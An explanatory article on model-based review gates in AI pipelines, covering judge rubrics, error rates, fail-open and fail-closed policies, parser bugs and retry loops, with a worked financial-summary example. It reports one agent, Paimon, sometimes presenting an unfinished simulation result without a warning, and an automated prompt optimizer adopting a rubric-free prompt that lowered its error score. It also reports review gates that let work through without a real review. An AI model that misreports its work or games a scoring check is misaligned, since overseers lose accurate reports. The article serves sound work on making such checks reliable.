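# Model-based review gates and why they must be able to reject work

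## What is a review gate, and what does the model in it decide?

A review gate is a point in an automated pipeline where a reviewer must approve a piece of work before it can continue. In many AI pipelines, the reviewer is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. The model or agent that produces the work is called the worker, and the model that reviews it is called the judge. The verdict is the judge's decision in a form that code can act on.

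Suppose the worker is an agent (a language model that uses tools and works through several steps on its own) that drafts a one-page summary of a company's quarterly results from the company's filing and some news coverage. The judge reviews the draft before the next step in the pipeline emails it to clients, and returns "approve" or "reject" with a list of problems. If revenue growth is 12% in the draft but 2% in the filing, the gate should stop the draft from being sent.

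OpenAI's *Financial Research Agent Example* has nearly this structure. One agent plans web searches, another runs them, two specialists write up fundamentals and risks, a writer assembles the report, and a last agent audits it. OpenAI instructs the auditor to verify that the report is internally consistent, clearly sourced and free of unsupported claims. The auditor must return `verified`, a true-or-false value that code can act on, and `issues`, a description of what is wrong for whoever repairs the report. A report marked false still goes out unless the surrounding code reads `verified` and takes a different path.

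A judge's input limits the errors it can catch. A judge that receives only the draft can notice that two paragraphs give different revenue figures, but not that a figure repeated consistently is wrong. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) illustrates the problem with this chain of reasoning: Qatar hosted the 2022 World Cup, the capital of Qatar is Dubai, so the answer is Dubai. The chain reads fluently and its last step follows from the one before, so a judge without source documents has nothing in its input to distinguish it from a well-supported chain.

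So the judge of the financial summary needs the filing as well as the draft, or a way to fetch it. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses that term for judges that gather evidence or run targeted checks (retrieving a document, inspecting files, delegating a sub-check) and base their verdict on the results. No judge in a running pipeline can see what happens later, though. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges on agents' work, reproduces this limit by giving the judge the information the agent had at a given step and the agent's output, but nothing from later steps.

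### From a rubric to a decision

Researchers and developers call this use of a model LLM-as-judge. It requires a rubric (the list of criteria), a prompt containing the rubric and the work, and a set format for the answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where they were looking for a cheap substitute for human raters in ranking chatbots. Their main judge, GPT-4, agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, while humans agreed with each other on 81%. These figures are for 2023 models and measure agreement on which of two answers people prefer, not on whether a piece of work is fit to use.

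The model's answer can be approve or reject, or it can be a score that the gate compares with a threshold. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* documents a gate of the second kind, built into software that relays requests to models. The developer writes the criteria and gives each a weight, with the weights totalling 100. The judge model scores the response from 0 to 100 on each criterion, with reasons, and the overall score is the weighted average. If the overall score is below the threshold, which is 80 by default, the software blocks the response and returns an error that includes the judge's scores.

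Suppose the summary's rubric gives accuracy a weight of 60 and clarity a weight of 40. A clearly written draft with a doubtful revenue figure gets 70 for accuracy and 100 for clarity, so it passes with an overall score of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82. With weights of 80 and 20, the same draft gets 76 and fails, even though the judge's scores for accuracy and clarity have not changed. A team that cannot tolerate wrong figures would do better to set a separate minimum for accuracy, so that a high clarity score cannot make up for a low accuracy score.

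In some designs, the model gives a probability instead. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the judge returns a reason of at most 300 characters, then a number between 0 and 1, its probability that the answer is correct. The reason comes first because a language model generates its output from left to right, so the number can draw on the reasoning before it.

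All of these choices are part of the gate. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats the judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (how the model picks its words) and threshold, and applies validation to the whole set. Agreement with human raters does not calibrate a new threshold. A team that tested its gate with a threshold of 80, then lowered it to 70 because it was rejecting too many drafts, is running an untested gate.

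### The evaluator-optimizer loop

A gate that rejects a draft leaves the pipeline without a summary, so most designs send the draft back. In December 2024 Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang named this pattern the evaluator-optimizer workflow, in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. One model call generates a response, another evaluates it and gives feedback, and the two repeat in a loop. They recommend the pattern when the evaluation criteria are clear and refinement brings measurable value. Two signs of a good fit are that the worker's output demonstrably improves when a person spells out feedback, and that a model can supply such feedback. Both matter for the summary. A worker with no access to the filing cannot correct a wrong figure, however good the feedback is, and a judge that returns only "needs more rigour" doesn't tell the worker what to change.

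The same post uses "gate" to mean a simpler check, run in ordinary code between two steps of a fixed sequence. A review gate sits at the same point in the pipeline but uses a model's judgement.

In the short sample code in Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), the evaluator returns PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, along with written feedback. The loop ends only when the evaluator returns PASS. After either of the other verdicts, the code gives the worker all previous attempts and the latest feedback, and asks for a new version. The code sets no limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's later *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) tells developers to set both a quality threshold and a maximum number of iterations before they start.

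The worked example in the 2024 code also shows how much the verdict depends on the rubric. The task was to implement a stack, a simple data structure, with every operation running in constant time. The first attempt did that, and the evaluator's feedback described the core algorithm as "correct and efficient". The evaluator still returned NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT, citing error handling, type hints and missing documentation, because the prompt allowed PASS only if it had no further suggestions. Whether the rejection was sound depends on whether the team wanted more than working code.

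### Four outcomes and three rates

A draft is either good or bad, and the gate either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the agent writes 100 summaries, and a careful analyst later finds that 80 were good and 20 contained a material error. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

| | Gate approves | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 6 (false approvals) | 14 (caught) | 20 |
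| Good drafts | 72 (rightly passed) | 8 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of bad work that the gate rejects, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false-rejection rate is the share of good work that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Discrimination is the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate, here 60 percentage points, or 0.60.

If a stub replaces the judge, meaning placeholder code that returns "approve" regardless of the draft, all 20 bad drafts pass and the catch rate is 0%. All 80 good drafts pass too, so the false-rejection rate is also 0%. Discrimination is therefore zero, as it is for any gate whose verdict does not depend on the work, however strict the gate looks from outside.

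| Gate | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Discrimination | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 70% | 10% | 0.60 | 86 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50 (on average) |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 20 |

The last column is accuracy, which people tend to look at first. It makes the stub look better than it is, with 80 correct verdicts against the real judge's 86. If only 5 drafts in 100 were bad, the stub would be right 95 times and the judge, with its two rates unchanged, about 89 times.

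Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a real case of this kind. They compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 of the 917 acceptable responses. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has higher discrimination (0.61 to 0.49). A stub that approved all 1,000 responses would have been more accurate than either judge, at 91.7%. Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by discrimination, under its older name from diagnostic testing, Youden's J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the same quantity rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

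Papers differ on which case they call "positive", so their rates are easy to misread. Collot and colleagues treat a violation as positive, so their true-positive rate is the catch rate. Much work on benchmark grading treats a correct answer as positive, so its "sensitivity" is the share of good work approved and its "specificity" is the catch rate. Discrimination is the same under both conventions.

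Discrimination alone is not enough to choose a gate's threshold, however. Collot and colleagues advise using the threshold with the highest discrimination, which gives the two rates equal weight. That suits their purpose, comparing models, but a gate's two errors rarely do equal harm. Suppose a wrong summary in a client's inbox does 20 times as much harm as needlessly redoing a good one. The gate in the table then causes 6 × 20 + 8 = 128 units of harm. A stricter threshold that caught 18 of the 20 bad drafts and rejected 28 of the 80 good ones would have lower discrimination, 0.55, but would cause only 2 × 20 + 28 = 68 units. Which error is worse depends on the task. A practitioners' FAQ, hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, contrasts medical advice, where letting bad output through may do more harm, with creative writing, where blocking good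 output may.

### Grading for a benchmark and gating a running system

The LiteLLM software has a setting with two values, `block` and `log`, for handling responses that score below the threshold. Under `block`, the software withholds the response. Under `log`, it records the score and delivers the response anyway. The judge, the rubric and the score can be identical in both cases, but the judge controls the system only under `block`. Under `log`, it measures the system, as it would for a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models).

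Errors matter differently in the two uses. A benchmark reports an average over many verdicts, and statistics can correct an average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. In the terms used here it reads:

true share of good work = (share approved + catch rate − 1) ÷ discrimination

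For the 100 summaries, this gives (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.60 = 0.80, which is exactly the share that were good. This judge is therefore adequate for estimating how often the agent writes a good summary. The correction doesn't help the client who received one of the six false approvals, because it recovers how many drafts were bad, not which ones. A gate acts on each verdict individually, before there is an average to correct.

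For a judge that approves everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero. As Lee and colleagues point out, such a judge marks 100% of the work correct whatever the true share is. Its verdicts therefore contain no information about the work, and no correction can recover any. Some real judges are nearly this uninformative. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured discrimination from 0.09 to 0.67 for two judges marking exam answers in mathematics and biology, and found that corrected estimates became less reliable as discrimination fell.

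Some systems deliberately separate feedback from the decision about whether work passes. In the *Mimosa Framework* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for scientific research, a judge scores each completed run, and its feedback guides how the system rearranges its agents for the next one. Benchmark scripts decide whether a task is solved. They compare the output with known correct results and don't use the judge's scores. A gate must either accept or reject work, but a gradual score is more useful for training. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents an automatic grading feature the company is now retiring, advises developers to produce a smooth score rather than a pass/fail result, because gradual changes in the score indicate which improvements count during training, though the feature also provides a pass threshold.

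When a verdict controls an action, the rule that turns one into the other matters as much as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the rule while keeping the same judge, a small model called DeepSeek-R1-7B, which chose among candidate answers to 500 school mathematics problems. A plain majority vote got 55.8% right, and letting the judge pick freely got 56.8%. A rule that allowed the majority to be overridden by a checked calculation, but never by the judge's preference alone, got 58.2%. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. On a separate set of 30 questions that required looking up facts, letting the judge pick freely scored 10 points below the majority vote. Thirty questions is a small sample, and picking the best of several answers differs somewhat from approving or rejecting one, but a gate that obeys every verdict also lets its judge decide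 freely.

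## How does a gate come to approve everything?

The simplest way is for a developer to write it like this:

```python
def review(draft, filing):
    return {"verdict": "approve", "issues": []}
```

A gate may approve everything because it is a stub that always returns "approve", with the same inputs and the same form of verdict as a real judge. Before anyone has written a rubric, the team building the financial-summary pipeline may want to check whether drafts reach the review step, whether approved drafts reach the email step, and whether the log stores the verdict. A stub lets them check this in milliseconds, for free, and with the same result every time. However, it tests only the approval path. To see what the pipeline does with a rejected draft, the team needs a second stub that returns "reject".

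If the approving stub is still there when the pipeline goes live, the log will show an "approve" entry for every summary, even though no review happened. These entries look the same as those from a real judge. When a client complains about a wrong figure, whoever investigates will see that the draft passed review and look elsewhere for the cause. An easy precaution is to add a field to the verdict that names the reviewer as "stub", and to stop the pipeline from starting in production while the stub is in place.

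A search of the code will usually turn up a plain stub. A function that calls a real judge but can also approve work without its verdict is harder to notice.

### Approvals inside a real reviewer

Hasan Muhammad Sayeed released Honegumi RAG Assistant, an open-source tool, in 2025. It turns a plain-English description of an experiment into Python code for Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each new trial. GPT-5 writes the code by default. An optional reviewer, GPT-4o by default, can approve the code or ask for a revision. To save time, the reviewer is off unless the user adds `--review`.

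The reviewer in Honegumi RAG Assistant's *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer* prompts a model to judge code on six criteria, including correctness, completeness and whether the code would run. The model must answer "approve" or "revise". But the function can end the review in five ways, only one of which requires the model's approval.

| Situation, in the order the function checks | Result |
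|---|---|
| The writer produced no code | A short error comment becomes the final code |
| The writer has already revised twice | Approved, whatever the quality |
| No API key (the password for calling the model) is set | Approved, unless the code contains "TODO" or "NotImplementedError" |
| The judge answers | Approved, or back to the writer with feedback |
| The review call raises an error | Approved "by default" |

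The limit of two revisions keeps the writer and the judge from looping forever, and the documentation is open about it. It also means that no model reads the last version. The prompt tells the judge that it is on attempt 1 of 3, then 2 of 3, but a third review never takes place, because by then the function approves before calling the model. (How much bad work this lets through depends on the retry budget and the judge's error rates.)

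This branch may run more often than the developer intended, because the writer's and reviewer's prompts conflict. In Honegumi RAG Assistant's *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.code_writer*, the writer's instructions are to create a stub with clear TODO comments when the user has not explained how to compute the quantity being optimized, which the prompt describes as the common case. The reviewer's fifth criterion is that the code has no TODOs or placeholders. A reviewer that applied this criterion strictly would reject the first two versions for following the writer's instructions, and the third would pass without review.

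The missing-key branch is mostly harmless because, in a normal run, the writer needs the same key and stops with an error before the reviewer starts. The branch would matter if someone called the reviewer separately or replaced the writer with one that uses another provider. The review would then consist only of a search for two strings.

The error branch is the most serious. A comment in the source gives its purpose as "to avoid blocking pipeline". The branch catches every kind of error, so a script passes after a brief network failure just as it does after a permanent misconfiguration. If a user mistypes the name of the reviewer model, every review call fails and every script passes. The user sees a message that the review has begun, and the only visible difference from a real approval is that the line "Code approved!" is missing. The function stores the error message, but the ordinary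 run command returns only the script.

The writer and the judge also depend on the same provider. If that provider goes down after the earlier steps have finished, the writer's error handling returns the unmodified template under a comment that code generation failed. The judge then runs into the same outage and approves the template.

Honegumi RAG Assistant's *Changelog* lists version 0.1.7, of 20 October 2025, as the latest release. Neither that entry nor the list of unreleased changes mentions the approval branches. The project describes itself as a proof of concept, and its users are researchers who will probably read a script before running an experiment with it, so these choices may do little harm. The same code would be much riskier as the gate for automatic emails to clients.

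### A verdict that the pipeline never reads

A judge's rejection can also have no effect because the control flow depends on something else. This is the intended behavior of LiteLLM's `log` setting, but it can happen by accident in Honegumi RAG Assistant.

After a review, Honegumi RAG Assistant's *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.orchestrator* ends the run if a field called `final_code` has any content and sends the code back to the writer if it is empty. This works as long as only the reviewer fills the field, as the project's *honegumi_rag_assistant package* documents. But in streaming mode, where the code appears on screen while the model generates it, the writer fills in `final_code`. If the judge then rejects the draft, the reviewer adds its feedback but leaves the field alone, so the run ends and the user gets the rejected draft. Streaming is off by default, and comments in the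 writer's code assume that nobody combines it with review, but the function that assembles the pipeline doesn't prevent this.

The same file also produces misleading records. In debug mode, it prints the heading "FINAL APPROVED CODE" above the script even when the reviewer is off. A separate function for processing many problems never turns the reviewer on, yet it returns a list, documented as review feedback, that contains the writer's own message that it generated the code successfully. The function correctly reports a review count of zero, but someone who reads only the list could easily conclude that a reviewer had approved the code.

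Routing on the verdict itself avoids the streaming problem. The next step should run only if the verdict is "approve", and no other field should substitute for it.

### Empty reviews, default scores and misread words

A parser, the code that reads the judge model's reply, extracts the verdict from it. How the parser handles a reply it can't read is part of the gate's design, even if nobody thought of it that way.

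*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) describes an experiment in which one model solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and other models reviewed the solutions. The pipeline counted empty or unreadable reviews as acceptances and flagged them. The provider limited one reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, to 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per minute. In the first run, this limit left 29% of its reviews empty, so those solutions passed without review. The flags revealed the missing reviews, which the accept and reject verdicts alone would not have shown.

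Tanveer then shortened the reviewer's input, in part by showing only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, and reran every review. This hid the early steps of long solutions from the reviewer. 16% of the reviews still hit the limit and counted as acceptances.

In this final run the gate rejected 27 of 48 wrong answers, a catch rate of 56%. Tanveer calls this a lower bound, which is correct for the judge. The judge's catch rate on the wrong answers it reviewed could be anywhere from 56%, if all 16 missing reviews were of correct answers, to 84% (27 of 32), if all 16 were of wrong answers. For the gate, 56% is the actual catch rate, because the pipeline let the other 21 wrong answers through whether or not the judge had reviewed them. A team that saw only the 56% might pay for a better judge when it needed a higher rate limit.

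Other systems turn an unreadable reply into a number. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prototype in which a judge rated codebases from 1 to 5 while a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a line of placeholder text. Without a rubric, the judge replied in prose without ratings, and the parser caught the errors and filled in a 3 for every quality. Because a constant 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system adopted the placeholder prompt as the best so far. Wahi notes that every component had behaved as specified, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

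Always answering 3 gave a lower average error than a real judge, much as the approve-everything stub was more accurate than two real judges in the data from Collot and colleagues. If a review gate records a 3 whenever it can't read the judge's verdict, it rejects all such work when the pass mark is 4 and approves all of it when the pass mark is 3. A team that lowers the mark from 4 to 3 because the judge seems too strict therefore also makes the gate approve work with unreadable verdicts, probably without knowing it.

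Wahi also reports the opposite error. After a prompt change, an agent returned correct findings as a list, but the scoring script expected a single object and crashed. The crash could give correct work a pass rate of 0%.

A parser can also misread a clear reply. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) used a judge to grade trivia answers with labels that included CORRECT and INCORRECT. The first run produced 190 CORRECT verdicts and no INCORRECT ones, because the parser searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside every "INCORRECT". Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because the model answering the questions was too small to have got them all right, and because they had read some of its wrong answers. The same bug would affect a gate that searches for "approve", which also appears in "disapprove" and "I cannot approve this". A long run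 of reviews with no rejections is a reason to check the parser as well as the judge.

### Fail open or fail closed

A gate fails open if it lets work through when the review itself breaks, and fails closed if it holds the work. The choice matters more when reviews break often, and the measured rates of breakage vary widely.

- In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a judge returned valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) in at least 99.99% of calls, across 486,620 calls.
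- In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a strict parser rejected 211 of 612 replies, or 34%, only because the judge had wrapped its JSON in the marks that chatbots put around code. The rubric made a large difference: 188 of 306 replies were invalid under neutral criteria, and 23 of 306 under strict ones.
- *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, returned empty JSON in more than 60% of its replies in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Empty JSON is still valid JSON, so a parser that checks only the syntax would accept it.

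Suppose one review in five fails, whether or not the draft is good, and the judge is otherwise the same as in the financial-summary example.

| | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failed reviews | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| One in five fails, gate fails open | 56% | 8% | 0.48 |
| One in five fails, gate fails closed | 76% | 28% | 0.48 |

Discrimination drops by a fifth under both policies, because a missing review provides no information about the draft. The policy only determines whether the resulting errors are false approvals or false rejections. When 20 drafts in 100 are bad, holding unreviewed drafts stops one bad draft for every four good ones, so failing closed is better if a false approval does more than 4 times as much harm as a false rejection. When only 5 in 100 are bad, the break-even point rises to 19 times. At the ratio of 20 assumed earlier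 for client emails, failing closed is clearly better in the first case and only just better in the second.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a gate that screens the prompts developers send to coding agents, to keep confidential data from leaking. The gate blocks a prompt if there is a timeout (after 10 seconds by default), an unreadable reply, a network failure or an unknown decision. The justification is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

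The argument for failing open is availability. If a gate fails closed, an outage at the judge's provider stops all work, good and bad. A market summary that arrives a day late may be worthless. With a parser as strict as the one in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, a team would hold a third of its work over formatting marks, and might well switch the gate off. Failing open is easier to defend when most of the work is good, when mistakes are simple to undo, and when the work later goes through human review or a deterministic check.

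Review failures are rarely random. Long inputs run into token limits, and they may also have more room for errors. Under a fail-open policy, any input that reliably breaks the review also reliably passes, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

A pipeline can also use different policies for different actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safety gate for robots controlled by a language model, fails closed for ordinary actions, which the paper acknowledges reduces availability when the gate, the clock or the network is down. A stopped gate could also be dangerous if it kept the robot from reacting, so the paper proposes authorizing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, or asking for human help. It also warns against letting the controller execute the model's raw command because the gate has crashed. Similarly, the pipeline for the financial summary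 could hold the email when a review fails but still tell clients that the report is delayed.

### Recording "not reviewed"

Both policies lose information if the log stores the result as an ordinary approval or rejection. The pipeline can instead record a third state, "not reviewed", separately from the action it takes.

*JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a judge's verdict changes when the prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. It separates verdicts from refusals and malformed replies. If it counted refusals as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score for consistency. Refusals are easy to miss in code because each provider labels them differently: Anthropic's interface returns "refusal", OpenAI-compatible ones return "content_filter", and Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION".

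In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the parser removes formatting marks, looks for a JSON object, and then searches the text for one of the allowed labels. That last step needs protection against the INCORRECT bug. If all of these steps fail, the reply is labeled "unknown", which the study scores as a failure. Keeping this label made it possible to check whether that choice mattered, and on this dataset the result was the same whether unknowns were counted as failures, counted as passes, or left out.

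If a draft goes unreviewed, the gate can call the judge again, try a different judge, or hold the draft for a person. Calling the judge again is not a retry in the sense used here, because the judge has given the worker nothing to fix. If the pipeline treats an outage as a rejection, it will ask the worker to revise a draft that may be fine, without any criticism to work from.

Bernstein's *Fresh-context review gate* documents a gate that avoids most of these problems. Bernstein coordinates coding agents, and the gate decides whether their changes can merge into a project automatically. The judge receives only the specification, the change and the test output, and returns "pass", "fail" or "questions". Only "pass" permits a merge, and the project's tests check that the other two verdicts block it. The parser turns any unknown or unreadable verdict into "fail", so that, in the documentation's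 words, "a reviewer outage never silently green-lights a merge". The parser also removes the formatting marks that caused a third of the replies to fail in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, so failing closed should block fewer changes because of formatting.

The design still records an unreadable reply as a "fail", so its log will overstate how often the judge objected. The "questions" verdict doesn't solve this, since it is for cases where the judge has read the change and needs more information. The protection also depends on the merging code calling `blocks_merge()` and acting on the result. If a developer forgets the call, nothing reads the gate's verdict. Bernstein's *quality pipeline* describes another reviewer in the same project, which sends each change to a cheap model from a different provider. The class that defines this reviewer's settings turns it on by default, but the orchestrator's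 configuration turns it off, so it reviews nothing unless an operator enables it.

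## What has to happen after a rejection?

For a rejection to change what a pipeline delivers, five conditions have to hold:

1. The verdict determines which step runs next.
2. The rejected work cannot reach the step that would use it.
3. The criticism goes to something that can act on it.
4. The judge checks the revised work again.
5. The loop can end in some way other than approval.

The surest way to make a verdict binding is to have ordinary code determine what happens next. If a model decides what to do about a failed check, the result can vary from run to run. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, a system of agents that plans and runs simulations of atoms and molecules. The written procedure for one calculation required the coordinating agent to extend the simulation if a measure of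 fit came out below 0.97. The fit fell short in seven runs. The agent extended the simulation in three of them, reported the unfinished result with a warning in three others, and reported it without a warning in one. An `if` statement would have extended the simulation in all seven. Park and colleagues suggest that the user's request for a "quick" simulation may have contributed to the agent's inconsistency.

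Where the pipeline stores rejected work determines whether it stays out of the next step. If the writer saves every draft to the folder that the email step reads, the email step may send a rejected draft. AgentEnsemble, an open-source Java framework for agent pipelines, groups tasks into phases and can review each phase. Its *Phase-Level Review and Retry* describes a design in which the framework adds a phase's output to the shared results only after the phase's review loop has ended, and discards the output of earlier attempts.

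According to AgentEnsemble's user guide, *Phase Review and Retry*, when a phase is retried, the framework adds the criticism and the previous output to the prompt of every task in it. A model can use them, but a task written in ordinary code doesn't use the prompt, so a retry will probably produce the same output.

After a revision, the gate must check whether the reported fault is gone and whether the work as a whole is now good enough. *Sentry* (2026), a system that helps agents recover from failures, has a verifier for the first check. The verifier is prompted to judge whether a repair fixed the exact failure that triggered it, and to count the failure as unresolved if the repair introduces unsupported assumptions. A gate must also apply the full rubric, because a writer can remove a wrong revenue figure and introduce a wrong profit figure in the same revision.

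AgentEnsemble gives two contradictory accounts of what happens once a phase has used its two retries. According to the guide and the design document, the framework accepts the last output and continues, so the gate delays a bad draft without stopping it. According to *Quality Gates on Agent Pipelines*, AgentEnsemble's blog post about the same feature, the phase fails and the pipeline stops with an error. A team using the framework can find out which is true by running it with a stub that always asks for a retry. For a different kind of loop, AgentEnsemble's *Loops Examples* shows a setting that throws an error if the validator never passes the work, intended for cases where failing to converge means the output is broken.

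### The loop and its states

The following code gives the financial-summary pipeline a loop with five states: approved, retry, replan, escalate and failed.

```python
def gated_summary(request):
    plan = make_plan(request)
    sources = gather(plan)
    attempts, plans, issues = 0, 1, None

    while True:
        draft = write(plan, sources, issues)
        attempts += 1
        state, issues = review(request, plan, sources, draft)

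        if state == "retry" and attempts >= RETRY_BUDGET:
            state = "replan"
        if state == "replan" and plans >= PLAN_BUDGET:
            state = "escalate"

        if state == "approved":
            return "approved", draft
        elif state == "retry":
            continue
        elif state == "replan":
            plan = make_plan(request, plan, issues)
            sources = gather(plan)
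            attempts, plans, issues = 0, plans + 1, None
        elif state == "escalate":
            return ask_person(request, draft, issues)
        else:
            return "failed", None
```

The email step runs only if the function returns "approved". `ask_person` returns either "approved" with a draft or "failed", and it needs a deadline so that an unanswered question doesn't leave the pipeline waiting forever. An unknown state results in "failed", so a draft with a misspelled verdict isn't emailed. If the review itself breaks, `review` should call the judge again before returning anything.

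With a retry budget of three attempts and a limit of two plans, the writer produces at most six drafts before a person sees the problem. (The right budget depends on what each further attempt gains and costs.)

The judge can also return "failed" directly when no plan could succeed. If the company has not yet published its results, the correct output is a message saying so. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues tested this ability in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), using travel itineraries disrupted by a cancellation or closure. In 125 of their 500 cases, no valid itinerary remained. Four of the seven configurations recognized this every time, and the others did so in 98%, 68% and 48% of those cases. The configuration that scored 48% used the same method as two of those that scored 100%, but with a different model. Yuan and colleagues also distinguish "no solution exists" from "the system ran out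 of attempts". A pipeline's log should do the same, because only the second is a reason to try again with a larger budget.

### When rewriting cannot help

Suppose a client asks for a summary of the third quarter of 2026, and the planner writes "fetch the filing for the third quarter of 2025" as its first step. The 2025 filing gives revenue growth of 12%. The 2026 filing, which nobody has fetched, gives 2%. The writer accurately copies the 12% figure from the 2025 filing into the summary.

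A judge that only compares the draft with the fetched filing will approve it. A judge that also has the client's request can detect the wrong year and reject the draft. If the gate responds with a retry, the writer gets the criticism "wrong year" and the same 2025 filing. It can repeat the 12%, omit the figure, or make one up. The worst result is that it changes "2025" to "2026" in the heading and keeps the figures, because the next review may then find nothing obviously wrong. Retrying won't put the 2% into the draft, since the writer has no document that contains it. Replanning changes the fetch step, so the writer gets the correct figure.

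The judge can tell this apart from a writing mistake by checking separately whether the draft matches its sources and whether the sources match the request.

| What the judge finds | Where the fault is | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| The draft gives 12%, the correct filing gives 2% | The writing | Retry |
| The draft matches the filing, but the plan named the wrong year | The plan | Replan |
| The plan named the right year, but the fetch step returned another file | The fetch step | Retry that step |
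| Two official documents give different figures | The sources themselves | Escalate |
| The company has not published the results | Nothing the pipeline can change | Failed |

The judge therefore needs to see the request and the plan, and it must be able to name the faulty step in its verdict. For example, the reviewer prompt in AgentEnsemble's blog post asks for RETRY if the analysis is wrong and RETRY_PREDECESSOR if the data from the earlier phase looks incomplete or incorrect. RETRY_PREDECESSOR reruns an earlier step without changing the list of steps, and according to the AgentEnsemble guide, the original task description stays the same. In the example, the fetching agent would receive an instruction to get the 2025 filing along with criticism asking for the 2026 one. It might follow the criticism, but correcting the plan removes the conflict.

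The format in the blog post's prompt also leaves out the name of the earlier phase, which the guide requires. Under the guide's rules, unrecognized text counts as approval, and so does naming a phase that is not a direct predecessor. A judge that followed the prompt and correctly blamed an earlier step could therefore end up approving the work.

Judges will not always find the faulty step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, reports that early errors, such as splitting the task wrongly, may become visible only after a later step fails. Later errors tend to leave clearer evidence, such as a crashed script, close to where they happened.

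Another draft is also unlikely to help if the judge repeats the same objection after a substantially different draft. In *Soteria* (2026), a model wrote plans for an airline benchmark and a formal verifier checked them, with eight retries allowed. When the model had to write each plan as a single piece, 38 of 60 planning rounds produced a verified plan. Plans that violated the specification kept failing across retries because they needed a redesign. When the model could build plans from smaller parts that had already passed verification, 65 of 68 rounds succeeded, and most of the remaining failures were parsing and compilation errors, which retries can fix.

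*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a related rule to assign blame when agents get stuck in a loop. If the planner keeps issuing essentially the same command despite repeated errors, the planner is at fault. If it proposes valid new approaches and the agent carrying them out still fails, that agent is at fault.

A gate can also replan without a diagnosis whenever the retries run out, as the code above does when the judge keeps returning "retry". In the wrong-year example, this wastes two drafts and risks approving one with a corrected heading but uncorrected figures.

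### How much of the plan to change

Once the gate has decided to replan, it can repair part of the old plan or write a new one. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats this as a choice between three values:

- repair = V − quality lost − cost of repair − σ × steps changed
- new plan = V − cost of planning − σ × steps changed
- abandon = W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and W is the value of the best alternative, such as handing the task to a person. σ is the burden each changed step puts on people or agents who relied on the old plan. Repair takes more resources and gives worse results as the damage deepens, so under Tewari's assumptions there is usually a level of damage above which starting again is better than repairing. If a new plan is worth less than W, the choice is between repairing and abandoning.

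How much work a broken step affects depends on how many later steps rely on it. If every step is equally likely to break, the expected number of steps to recheck is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. Suppose the summary's plan has five steps: fetch the filing, analyze the results, fetch the news, analyze the risks, and write the summary from both analyses. There are six dependent pairs, so the average is 1 + 6/5 = 2.2 steps. If the five steps formed a single chain, the average would be 3. A wrong filing affects three steps (the fetch, the analysis of results, and the summary), while the news and risk steps can stay as they are.

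A pipeline that reruns fewer steps than this leaves old data in place. The AgentEnsemble design document acknowledges that when a review sends work back to an earlier phase, the framework reruns that phase and the one under review, but not other phases that have already used the old output. If a separate phase had drawn a chart from the 2025 filing, a corrected summary could still go out with that chart.

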